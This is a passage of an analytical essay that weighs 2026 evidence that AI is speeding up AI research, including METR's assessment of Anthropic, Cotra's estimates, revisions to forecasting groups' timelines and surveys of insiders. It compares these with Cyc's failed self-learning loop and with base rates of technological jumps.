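|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
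| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure of 1.4 could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent gains look larger than they were. It could also mean that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Overall, METR estimated about a doubling, on well-specified tasks only, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) left out some of these qualifications when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

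A year of progress at twice the old rate is a jump of one year by AI Impacts' formula, so this too is a change in growth rate if it lasts. But there may also have been a sudden jump. In dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader replotted the scores and found that they fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against this combination. Whether the gain came only from faster growth or partly from a jump matters for forecasts, because a gain from moving to a larger kind of model does not continue by itself. One year of data is too little to tell which is right.

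The cause of the acceleration matters even more for the feedback claim. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it. Tadepalli's objection concerns the computing power used for experiments rather than for training. If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a reason to buy them more chips. Once Tadepalli allowed for this, AI's share fell below half.

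Tripling labour alone would make software progress 1.8 times as fast by his formula, and tripling computing power as well would make it three times as fast. A loop that needs more chips at every turn can go no faster than companies can buy and install them, even if AI caused the extra spending and should get the credit.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result to how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

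1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software has sped up, it must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. If both had contributed equally before, for instance, software would have to go three times as fast to double the sum.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts this at four to nine times.
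3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own estimate. The agreement is weaker than it looks because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two either way, and it would be lower if the company had also given its researchers more computing power. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its size and wording and because people answer such questions inaccurately.

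### What laboratories count

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Counting code is easy but has much the same weakness as counting assertions, because eight times the code may contain much less than eight times the useful work.

An eightfold rise in code output is still informative. Suppose that before AI, researchers spent half their time writing code and half on other work, and that each piece of code needed a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding took no time, output could only double. An eightfold rise would mean either that AI had sped up the other work too, or that people were now writing code that needed less thought. Kwa, a METR researcher, built a model of this kind to estimate the speed-up from code output, though not all of his colleagues accepted its assumptions.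 A commenter on his model described the second possibility from experience, saying that a team could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed a better set of measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the first result for the share of research. If Anthropic keeps the definition of "leads" fixed and lets outsiders apply it, repeated results could form the kind of series that Cyc never had. Combined with the figures on computing power, they might also help settle Tadepalli's objection.

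METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length had been doubling every four months, and that in a November update some abilities were still improving exponentially. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who produced the update, also found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

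The models did much worse on tasks that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its report on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) likewise found a large improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research.

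The evidence on AI's research judgement is the closest parallel to Cyc's difficulty in getting common sense from text. Automating AI research requires good judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, but progress has been fastest in writing code and solving well-defined problems. If judgement improves more slowly, people will have to keep supplying it, and their time will limit how fast the research can go. The weakness may not last, since nobody has shown that judgement requires a different kind of training. But even if a benchmark average started rising twice as fast, we might learn little from it about judgement, the ability this research most needs.

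How much AI speeds up research today is different from how quickly that speedup is growing. The same two quantities, the height and the slope of the curve, caused confusion about Lenat's crossover. METR's doubling describes the height. Measuring the slope would require repeating the same measurement over time, ideally by comparing successive models on identical research work with identical computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. That is relevant, but Lenat also saw no obstacles in 1989.

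### Comparing the claim with Cyc's

The case for feedback in AI-accelerated research is clearly stronger than it ever was for Cyc. Proponents specify the quantities in the loop and a condition under which progress accelerates. People have estimated the terms of that condition from data, and AI already does a measurable part of the work, whereas Cyc did almost none of its own reading. The estimates are rough, and someone who accepts Tadepalli's formula could reasonably doubt that software alone would keep accelerating, but critics can now identify which number they dispute.

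Outside testing is also better, though far from complete. METR received no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models and could say publicly when the company had removed something. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, including why it credits AI with most of the speed-up.

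Even this limited access revealed more than Anthropic had published. In August the company had publicly acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one of Anthropic's main indicators. No outsider ever checked Cycorp's claims about Cyc's progress so closely.

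The units have changed almost as often as Cyc's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, first based its forecasts on METR's time horizons. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the task length required from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

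By August the group had found what it called huge weaknesses in the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knew what task length, if any, would correspond to an Automated Coder, and that people disagreed about whether the trend should steepen. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. These were sensible reasons to change, and anyone can restate the earlier forecasts by applying the new measures to older models. But like Lenat, the group chose both the threshold and the measure of progress towards it after seeing new results.

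The dates have moved at every review as well:

| Date of review | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely some time in 2027 (the whole group) |

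A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. All of these changes brought the date closer, while Lenat's date kept moving further away. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had badly underestimated the pace, giving less than a 4 percent chance of reaching that level by November.

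A forecast that moves earlier after fast progress is in a much healthier state than one that moves later after a missed deadline. It is still hard to rely on a date that shifts by a year or more in a single quarter. The group checked its new forecast with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
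| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but all the methods rely on recent data, mostly from one company. Lenat and Feigenbaum were similarly reassured by three estimates that all came to about a million frames. Lifland and colleagues did test how much their forecast depended on a single observation. When they also required the model to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later because the added constraint implied slower growth in AI's contribution.

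### What past jumps and failed loops can tell us

Present claims of sudden gains could be compared with the base rate of such gains. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*). AI Impacts also lists 53 smaller or less certain jumps.

Dividing ten by 37 would not give the chance of a large jump in a typical technology, because the researchers were looking for jumps. Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reports that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. One event can also show up in several measures. Estimating a rate would require choosing technologies at random and counting the jumps in each. The survey does show that very large jumps are possible, so it would be wrong to dismiss one in AI by arguing that technology always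 advances smoothly.

Some jumps also occurred in measures that few people had been trying to improve, where easy gains may have remained. These jumps are a poor guide to AI benchmarks, which many companies are competing to raise. More importantly, the survey counts jumps, while the claim about AI research is mainly about a lasting speed-up.

The reading projects are an even smaller sample. Of the seven main ones, only Cyc, the KnowItAll group and NELL were really meant to teach themselves in a loop, and none took off. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate a chance from so few cases. If no success rate was more likely than any other beforehand, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

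(successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

After no successes in three attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next attempt a 20 percent chance of success. Counting all seven projects lowers that to 11 percent. Both figures are too precise, because the three loops shared ideas and sources of text, and because people tend to remember the failures that make good stories. A careful reader would start out doubtful about a new loop, but a good measurement of its feedback should quickly outweigh an estimate based on three cases.

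Several people drew much stronger conclusions from Cyc. Hanson, for example, took Cyc's small share of common sense as a sign that human-level AI was far off. A sceptic in 1995 who said that Cyc would not learn mostly by itself from text was right, but the broader claim that no machine would get broad knowledge from text held for only about 25 years before it turned out to be very wrong. Cyc's failure was evidence about hand-built logic on the computers of the time, and it could not show how well neural networks would work with thousands of times more text and computing power. Lenat and Feigenbaum made the same kind of mistake when they dismissed larger neural networks as a false hope.

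### Insiders and outsiders in 2026

People who build AI still expect much faster progress than most other people do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with adults in the United States.

| Answer | Anthropic staff | US adults or workers |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% |
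| AI already cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% |

The last row, which for the public covers only people who use AI at work, suggests part of the reason. Staff have better access to new models and do work that AI is especially good at, such as programming. They may be seeing early what others will see later, or generalizing from tasks that suit AI unusually well.

Independent forecasters gave much later dates for a harder milestone. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who assumed it would happen this century, the median expert answered 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on short-term political and economic questions, answered 2047. These answers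 don't directly contradict Anthropic's staff, since an AI could make one great discovery long before it could do every office job. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's assessment.

Lenat's record is a reason to be wary of insiders' forecasts, since he knew more about Cyc than anyone and was wrong about its crossover for three decades. Recent insiders have done much better. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Developments that company leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

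That record covers only a short period in which investment was steady and the methods worked, and company leaders gain when investors believe in rapid progress. Forecasting that AI will keep improving for another year is also much safer than forecasting that it will start to improve itself. Lenat would have done reasonably well at predicting how many assertions his staff could type in over the next 18 months. He was wrong about the step that required Cyc to do the work, and the equivalent step in AI research had only just begun when Todd compiled his scores.
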